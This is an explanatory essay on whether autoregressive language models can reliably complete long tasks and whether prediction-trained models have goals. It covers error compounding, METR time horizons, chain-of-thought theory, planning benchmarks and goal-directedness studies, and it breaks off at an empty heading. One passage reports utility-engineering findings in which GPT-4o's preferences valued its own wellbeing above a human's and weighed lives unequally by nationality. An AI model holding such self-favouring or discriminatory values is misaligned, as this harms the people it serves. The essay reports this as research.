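The second line of a couplet takes about ten tokens, but people now ask language models to write whole programs, which can take many thousands. Two well-known arguments hold that a system that writes one token at a time cannot do this reliably. Yann LeCun argues that its errors will accumulate, and Subbarao Kambhampati argues that it does too little computation before each token. Both arguments are about how models generate text, whereas the failure in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding problem came from teacher forcing during training.

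### The compounding-error formula

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard while working for Meta, declared that autoregressive language models "are doomed". He supposed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent and an answer of 200 tokens, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. A lower error rate only delays the collapse:

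| Length of answer | *e* = 1% | *e* = 0.1% | *e* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 2,000 tokens | almost 0 | 14% | 82% |
| 20,000 tokens | almost 0 | almost 0 | 14% |

LeCun's slide adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three of them, and the version of the formula that Bachmann and Nagarajan analyse adds a fourth:

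- The error rate is the same at every position.
- Errors are independent of one another.
- The model never recovers from an error.
- There is only one right answer, which the model has to match token for token.

The first two assumptions can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and has an error rate of 2 per cent per token on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent. But if each answer is 200 tokens long, it gets all the easy answers right and about 2 per cent of the hard ones, so 51 per cent of its answers are correct, compared with 13 per cent if the error rate were 1 per cent on every task. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman.

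LeCun's own version doesn't need the fourth assumption, because his slide shows a tree of correct answers. But it isn't obvious which answers belong in the tree. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 is 54. No, it is 56." If this counts as a correct answer, then writing "54" did not take the model outside the tree, and *e* covers only the mistakes the model fails to correct. These could be much rarer than mistakes in general. The formula would still hold, but nobody could work out *e* by counting all of a model's mistakes.

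### Adding a chance of recovery

A simple model with two states shows how much recovery matters. At each step, the writer is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it has a probability *e* of going off, and if it is off track, it has a probability *c* of correcting itself. The probability *p* of being on track changes from one step to the next like this:

*p*(next) = *p* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

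It settles where the two kinds of change balance, at *c* / (*c* + *e*). With *e* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.2, that is 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95 per cent:

| Step | On track, no recovery | On track, *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 200 | 13% | 95% |
| 2,000 | almost 0 | 95% |

The error rate is the same in both columns, but with recovery the length of the text hardly matters after the first few steps. The result depends on how *c* compares with *e*. A writer that corrects itself at only 0.1 per cent of steps would end up on track 9 per cent of the time.

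If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each token, its chance of writing 200 tokens without one is 13 per cent. Correcting slips helps when only the end result matters, as in a calculation or a program that the model can revise. It doesn't help with an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person. LeCun's formula still applies to these permanent slips. If they make up one slip in a hundred, the model has about a 98 per cent chance of avoiding them over 200 steps, but less than a 40 per cent chance over 10,000.

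A model can recover from mistakes in several ways. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can revise a wrong answer in its written reasoning, so the probability of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest a separate program that checks for errors and makes the model go back. Miranda proposes using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test whether the formula or one that allows for recovery better predicts how success falls with length, but gives no results.

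### Models misled by their own mistakes

A controlled experiment shows that the formula can also be too optimistic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or factual knowledge, so the experiment measured only how long the models could carry out simple instructions.

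All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed the first 15 turns without an error less than half the time. If a model had a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, its chance of a perfect record would not fall to half until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of earlier turns. When they corrected all the earlier answers, the largest models they tested were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not the main problem. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further the more they inserted, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from pretraining, because a model that has learned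 to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

Errors are therefore not independent in these models, and the dependence makes long tasks harder. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may direct a model toward completing the task instead of continuing the text, or the models may do better because they work out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without written reasoning, which gives some support to the second explanation. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

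Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's formula to make a more hopeful point. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of 50 per cent, this gives 69 steps when *p* is 99 per cent and 693 when *p* is 99.9 per cent. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, lets the model manage tasks about ten times as long.

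### How long are the tasks that models complete?

The research organisation METR measures how well models do on realistic long tasks. Its tests use agents, which are language models connected to programs that let them run commands and read the results. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

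| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (released August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected the values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20 per cent. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider the figures robust.

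These horizons are measured in human working time, not tokens, and success half the time is a low standard for most work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that models' horizons were four to six times shorter at an 80 per cent success rate. The paper also used only tasks that a program could score.

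Even so, the horizon grew about 200 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and both models write one token at a time. Writing this way therefore can't by itself make fatal errors too frequent for long tasks. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a 12-hour task and succeeds half the time. By LeCun's formula, it makes a fatal error about once every 144,000 tokens. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, it would almost never finish.

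Better recovery from mistakes may explain part of the progress. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and noticed that newer models were much better than GPT-4 at adapting instead of repeating an action that had not worked. The newer models still had trouble when a task gave them no clear feedback.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The formula also predicts how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

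Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this simple rule fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own more complicated curve. An agent with a constant failure rate would have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. The rule predicts that the horizon for an 80 per cent success rate is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and that the horizon for a 99 per cent success rate is one-seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, and at 12 hours their success rate was still above 20 per cent, compared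 with the 6 per cent that a constant failure rate would have meant.

Ord withdrew the idea of a constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, in which the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

Here *s* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is less than 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a *k* of 0.6 means a 20 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task, about three times what the constant rate predicts. But the agent would fail more often on very short tasks than the constant rate predicts. Ord warns that another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times longer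 than Hamilton's, so nobody knows how long the tasks are that agents can complete with high reliability.

A falling curve doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the others:

| Length of task | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Average |
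|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 87% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 76% | 41% |

The failure rate is constant within each task, but the average success rate falls more slowly than it would if every task had the same failure rate. A single rate would take the average from 72 per cent at one hour to 26 per cent at four. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual horizon curves cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however accurately METR measures them.

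Zhao's solution is to compare repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant failure rate, the probability of succeeding twice at a one-hour task is the same as that of succeeding once at a two-hour task. Success at the two-hour task is less likely than that if the failure rate rises during a task, and more likely if it falls. Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in the older release of the data, the rate seemed to rise, but in the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

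These conclusions rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that short and long tasks have the same range of difficulty. Zhao also says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding in this single-author preprint, though the author checked the results. The rate could also appear to rise only because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for a model.

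Zhao's paper includes a simpler finding, from Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, that bears more directly on LeCun's argument. When a model attempted the same METR task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent. This means that a model largely either can or can't do a particular task. If failures came mainly from random slips spread evenly over the tokens, we would expect the attempts to disagree more often.

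### What LeCun argues now

LeCun was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In a talk in Paris in September 2026, he said they were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

He has recently put more weight on a different objection, which doesn't depend on the formula. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" (quoted in Brown University, 2026). He wants systems that use a world model to predict the results of several possible action sequences, then choose the best one. His proposed design, JEPA, learns by predicting an abstract representation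 of what comes next instead of every detail.

In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun accepted that language models work well in coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is based on manipulating symbols. For everyday tasks that need common sense and planning, he said, "they're just never going to get there." METR's tasks come mostly from the areas he exempts, so long time horizons do not refute his claim about everyday tasks. But the formula also applies to code, which is a sequence of tokens too. If the formula were enough to rule out long tasks, language models should also fail at long programs.

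### A fixed amount of computation per token

Kambhampati's argument would apply even to a model that made no random errors. He and his coauthors argue, in a 2024 passage quoted by Maar and colleagues, that a system that spends the same amount of time on every token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". LeCun makes the same complaint on one of his slides, where he says that language models have a constant number of computational steps between input and output.

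A transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers. GPT-3, for example, uses each of its 96 layers once per token, whether it is adding 2 and 2 or solving a difficult puzzle. The amount of arithmetic per token grows with the length of the text, because each layer can draw on every earlier token. But the number of steps the model can do in sequence for each token, with each step using the result of the last, stays the same.

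A shell game shows why this matters. Suppose there are five cups in a row, with a ball under the first, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then 5, then 2. A network with a fixed number of layers can't give each swap its own layer when the list is long. It can use fewer layers by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. However many layers the network has, some list will be too long for this method.

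*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer that answers immediately, whatever method it uses, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems without getting unreasonably wide as the input grows. Most complexity theorists believe that following the cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps is outside this class, though nobody has proved it. The theorem assumes that the precision of the network's arithmetic grows only slowly with the length of the input, which is realistic.

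Kambhampati is therefore right that there are problems a transformer can't solve in general when producing a single token. This limit comes from the architecture rather than next-token prediction, since a transformer with the same layers would face it if developers had trained it on another objective. The limit also doesn't rule out preparing a rhyme or an article a few words ahead, because that takes few successive steps.

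### What written reasoning adds

A model doesn't have to answer immediately. In the shell game, it can write the ball's position after each swap: 3, 5, 2. To write each position, it only has to read the previous one and look up the next swap. It uses all its layers again for every token, and the written text carries results from one pass to the next, so the number of successive operations grows with the length of the chain of thought.

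Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, also from 2023. The answer depends on how many tokens the model writes before it answers:

| Length of the chain of thought | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No intermediate tokens | Only problems within TC⁰ |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Slightly more |
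| Grows in proportion to the input's length | Also every problem like the shell game, where the solver updates one of a fixed number of states at each step |
| Grows as any fixed power of the input's length | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last class includes sorting, finding the shortest route on a map and most of what people use computers for. The results for longer chains assume a small change to the standard design.

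These theorems refute the claim that a system with a fixed amount of computation per token can never carry out a long computation. But they show only that suitable weights exist, and as with the chain rule, training might not find them. Written reasoning also brings back LeCun's problem, because each extra token is another chance to make a mistake. A model needs long chains of thought to get around the limit on computation, but it benefits from them only if it is accurate and can recover from its mistakes.

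The adding task shows how well this works in practice. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the largest number they could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more. With reasoning, the results were very different:

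| Model (2025) | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula for *H*, GPT-5 would need to get 99.99 per cent of the steps right, or correct enough of its mistakes to get the same result. The theorem about fixed layers doesn't fully explain why models fail without reasoning, since a transformer could in theory add many numbers in parallel. The models may never have learned to do so. Sinha and colleagues warn that success on their artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

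### Planning with blocks

Kambhampati's group also tested planning directly with PlanBench, which LeCun cited on a slide headed "no planning!". It includes problems from Blocksworld, a standard test in AI research. The model gets a description of stacks of blocks and has to list the moves that turn them into a different arrangement, lifting one block at a time. Putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up always works, though it may not give the shortest plan. This takes at most two placements per block, so a chain of thought of moderate length is enough.

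A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules but disguises the names, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking one becomes "feast". A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules.

Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported results for both in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, from September 2024. They used 600 small problems:

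| Model (2023–24) | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 35% | under 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | under 5% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The low scores on the disguised version suggest that the earlier models relied on familiar descriptions of stacking blocks, much as GPT-4 could decode common ciphers but not rare ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote a long chain of thought before answering, did far better on both versions, though disguising the names reduced its successes by almost half. It solved only 24 per cent of a set of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves.

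Newer models have narrowed the gap with planning programs. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered every model's score, though less than it had for earlier models. A system that can't plan would not match LAMA on new problems, whether or not the names were disguised. The drop suggests that these models still do better when a problem is worded like text they have seen.

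### Checks outside the model

Kambhampati's argument is about what a language model can do "on its own", so it doesn't rule out a larger system that includes one. The paper that contains the argument, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposes that a language model should suggest plans and a separate program should check them. If a model produces a valid plan 35 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, a system with a perfect checker would find a valid plan within ten attempts almost 99 per cent of the time.

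Real attempts are not independent. If the model always solves the same 35 per cent of problems and never solves the others, ten attempts are no better than one. The agreement between repeated attempts in METR's data suggests that this is a serious problem. A checker can help more by reporting which move broke a rule, because the model then has new information when it tries again.

The fixed number of layers limits what a model can work out before it writes a single token. The length of the tasks it can complete depends on the whole system: how accurate each step is, how much the model can write, and whether anything reveals a mistake in time to correct it. Programmers have compilers and tests that reveal mistakes within seconds, and mathematicians increasingly have proof checkers. A person negotiating a contract or running a school may not discover a mistake for months. This difference, rather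 than writing one token at a time, could explain why LeCun sees language models succeed at code and mathematics and struggle elsewhere.

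## Can a system trained to predict have goals?

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that language models have no goals, however long the tasks they complete. He made the argument in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so he thinks a system without goals isn't intelligent. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is next-token prediction, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." His reason was that predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive.

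During pretraining, a model's guesses don't change the text that follows, so training never favours a computation for steering events. Similarly, someone paid to forecast football results may know as much as a coach about what wins matches, but isn't paid to use that knowledge to win them.

Sutton also says that language models have no "right thing to say", because they get no signal during a conversation about whether they said it. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and the learner can check whether it received any. He adds that an unexpected reply doesn't change a language model. Patel objects that a model working on a maths problem often notices that its approach is wrong and tries another. Sutton is talking about lasting changes to what a system has learned, and most models in use do keep the same weights throughout a conversation. But a system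 can pursue a goal without learning anything new. A chess program with fixed weights can still adjust its play when its opponent makes an unexpected move.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

### Whose goals?

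The claim that a language model has goals can mean that it wants to predict well, that it represents the goals of the people and characters in a text, or that the trained system itself pursues outcomes.

*Against LLM Reductionism* argues that training on prediction profoundly shapes a model's output, but that we don't know whether the trained model itself optimises for prediction. People who say that a model "only wants to predict the next token" are claiming that it does. A model that optimised for prediction would have a reason to write text that makes later tokens easy to predict, such as the same word over and over, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Weaker models do sometimes get stuck in loops, but an accurate predictor with no goals could do the same, because a text that has repeated a phrase ten times will probably repeat it again.

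The claim about writers and characters has better support. Someone predicting the rest of a complaint letter will do better if they work out that its writer wants a refund. The writer's goal is a hidden state, like the dry and wet spells in the weather diary. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely writer, and that representations of these then influence what the models write. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots as playing a role in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). On this view, a model writing a villain's lines may represent the villain's aim and produce words that suit it, but the aim belongs to the villain and not to the model, which could equally write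 the detective's lines.

Sutton denies that the trained system itself pursues outcomes. Someone can agree with him and still accept that the system represents other people's goals. The difference between pursuing a goal and representing one matters less once a model can run commands, because a model playing a character who wants to send an email may then send a real one.

### What would count as a goal

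A workable definition of a goal has a behavioural part and an internal part. A system with a goal keeps acting to bring about some outcome and finds another way when an obstacle blocks the usual one. It also represents that outcome internally, and this representation causes its actions.

The behavioural part excludes habits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that habitual behaviour is relatively insensitive to the value of its results, whereas goal-directed behaviour involves choosing actions according to their outcomes. Psychologists can test for this by devaluing a reward. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they make the food unappealing and see whether the rat keeps pressing.

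Behaviour alone can't show that a system has a goal, because a machine like Blockhead could have stored a suitable response to every obstacle. The best evidence that a represented outcome guides the system's behaviour would come from changing that representation. The system should then start working towards the new outcome, much as the Othello network chose different moves when researchers edited its internal representation of the board. A system could have a goal in this sense without having feelings or being conscious.

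### What reward training changes

Sutton himself allows an exception for mathematics. When Patel mentioned models that solve Olympiad problems, Sutton said they "can have a goal to find the proof" and are in some way given that goal. He thinks mathematics differs from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. But the exception shows that premise 1 of the general argument, which describes pretraining, is incomplete for most models in use.

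Developers give models these goals with reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the program changes the weights like this:

change in weights ∝ ∇ log *p*(true next token | earlier tokens)

The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to move the weights to raise what follows it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, and the program scores them. A simple version of the update, called a policy gradient, is

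change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log *p*(whole answer | prompt)

Sutton helped invent methods of this kind. The update makes answers that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

In a well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but the tempting answer is 10p. Suppose that nine out of ten web pages say 10p, and that a pretrained model has matched them, so it gives "5p" a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that a single number, *z*, controls the odds of the right answer. A small increase in *z* raises the log probability of "5p" at a rate of 0.9 and lowers that of "10p" at a rate of 0.1.

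We can compare pretraining on ten such pages with reward training on ten of the model's answers, one of which is right. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.1.

| | Effect of raising *z* | Weight in pretraining | Weight in reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | +0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each of nine wrong answers | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Total push on *z* | | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 |

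Further pretraining doesn't change the model, because its predictions already match the web pages. Reward training raises the probability of the right answer, "5p". With a step size of 0.5, one update raises *z* by 0.45, which takes that probability from 10 to about 15 per cent. Further updates can take it close to 100 per cent, even though most web pages still give the answer as 10p.

Reward training also removes the feature of pretraining that Sutton objects to. The model's own tokens stay in the text, so its early choices affect what it can do later, and the reward applies to the whole answer. A step that few people would write becomes more likely if it leads to success.

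Pretraining still matters, because the program can only reward answers that the model produces. If all ten answers are wrong, they all have the average reward, and the weights don't change. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right on each answer will get all ten wrong 35 per cent of the time, and a model with a 0.1 per cent chance will do so 99 per cent of the time. Patel similarly said that imitation gives a model a chance of getting some answers right. Sutton accepts that people can in principle begin with human knowledge, but he says this approach has always lost in practice to methods that learn from experience.

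Some post-training is still imitation, because training on chosen examples uses the same kind of update as pretraining. Boris the Brave describes two main kinds of reward training. One uses human feedback to teach a model to be helpful or to refuse certain requests. The other has the model write out its reasoning on a problem, then rewards it if a program finds the answer correct. As a commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* puts it, developers train reasoning models to reach a goal by reasoning, rather than to predict how people reason.

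### Two chess programs

Garrin McGoldrick, quoted by Stephen Downes, illustrates the change by comparing two chess programs. One predicts which move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move with the highest probability of winning, and has also learned from games it generated by exploring. McGoldrick says it would be strange to call the second program a next-move predictor, although both produce a next move.

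Suppose that 70 per cent of grandmasters in some position would move a rook, which wins half the time, and 5 per cent would sacrifice a knight, which wins 60 per cent of the time. A program trained to imitate grandmasters would move the rook, while one trained to win would sacrifice the knight. The difference would be even clearer after a series of blunders. A good imitator might blunder again, since players who have made several blunders tend to make more, but the program trained to win would try to recover.

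The program trained to win might have learned a large collection of good habits without representing victory at all, so the comparison doesn't show that it has a goal. Inferring a goal from the reward would repeat the redescription fallacy, with reward in place of prediction. Boris the Brave says that after reinforcement learning a model makes choices that lead to good outcomes overall. This describes what the training favours, but researchers still have to find out how the model makes those choices.

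### Do models make full use of their abilities?

One way to look for goals in behaviour is to give a model a task and see whether it does as well as it can. A poor result doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness, because the model may not have the necessary skills. Everitt and colleagues therefore define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

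GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. Suppose a model has to stack two blocks to make the tallest possible tower. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. The model could reach 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, but it reaches only 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

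The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10 per cent, but a model could repeat them and average the results. For a 10 cm block, averaging 25 measurements would reduce the typical error from 1 cm to 0.2 cm. The researchers first gave each model only the measuring task, to find out how well it could measure.

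Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what its measuring skills allowed.

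Some of the tests also added obstacles. One replaced 20 per cent of a model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still built the towers about as well as their separate skills predicted. In another test, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell when it reached a certain height. The model could then stop or rebuild. Models that scored higher on the main measure generally rebuilt more, though the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern.

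The models also ranked in a similar order across the main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of each model. But the researchers set all the goals in the prompt. A model might also have stopped measuring early because its developers had trained it to give short answers, in which case it was balancing the prompt against another aim. The tests therefore show that models can work persistently, if not always fully, towards goals that people give them, but not whether models have goals of their own.

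### Looking for a goal inside an agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored the map, or swapped the start and the goal.

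In some grids, the agent had to fetch a key to unlock a door before it could reach the goal. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which amounts to a devaluation test because the key was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the shortest route took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and didn't always suppress this association when the task made it irrelevant. The agent behaved mostly as if it had a goal, but some of its behaviour looks like habit.

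A nonlinear probe could read a rough map of the grid from the model's activity before the model began to reason. Its estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids (15 by 15). This isn't surprising, because the prompt contained the map. The result shows that the model had represented the goal's location, but not that it was trying to get there.

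The researchers also compared the agent's mistakes with the map they had decoded. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This is some evidence that the agent was heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. But often two of the four possible moves lead towards a goal, so some of these mistakes would have matched the decoded map by chance.

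A second probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The map had become harder to read after reasoning, so the model may have replaced information about the grid with information about what to do next.

None of these results shows that a representation of the goal caused the agent's moves. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the probabilities of the agent's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the map or just before the move. They describe these experiments as preliminary and say that establishing a causal link is still an open challenge. Replacing all the activity at the map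 tokens is also nearly the same as giving the model a different map, so it doesn't isolate a goal. The agent meets much of the behavioural part of the definition, but it hasn't yet been shown to meet the internal part.

### Do models have preferences of their own?

The goal square came from the prompt. To look for values that nobody had put there, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Their list of 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then tested whether each model's choices fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because a model may answer differently when asked again, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

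P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the difference into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would have produced cycles in a quarter of the triples. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

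Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

The consistency of the models' preferences is evidence against the idea that they repeat unrelated opinions from their training text. But ranking outcomes consistently doesn't require having a goal, just as a film critic can rank a thousand films consistently without trying to get any of them made. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preferences of larger models resemble one another, which they suspect comes from pretraining on much of the same data. The models could therefore be expressing attitudes they learned to predict.

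Later work suggests that the rankings also depend on what a model is writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no such context. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model would give ten lives in one region for one life in another, a change of that size would raise the ten to about 25 or lower it to about four. Changing the context had a much larger effect than rewording the question. In a separate test of attitudes to countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most context-sensitive of the five models.

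This is roughly what one would expect if a model represents the values of whoever would write each kind of text. Trhlik and colleagues didn't tell the models to play a character, but a request for a Reddit post suggests something about its author. The result means that a single list of a model's preferences can be misleading. It doesn't prove that models have no values of their own, since people also express different values around different people.

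### Do the preferences motivate anything?

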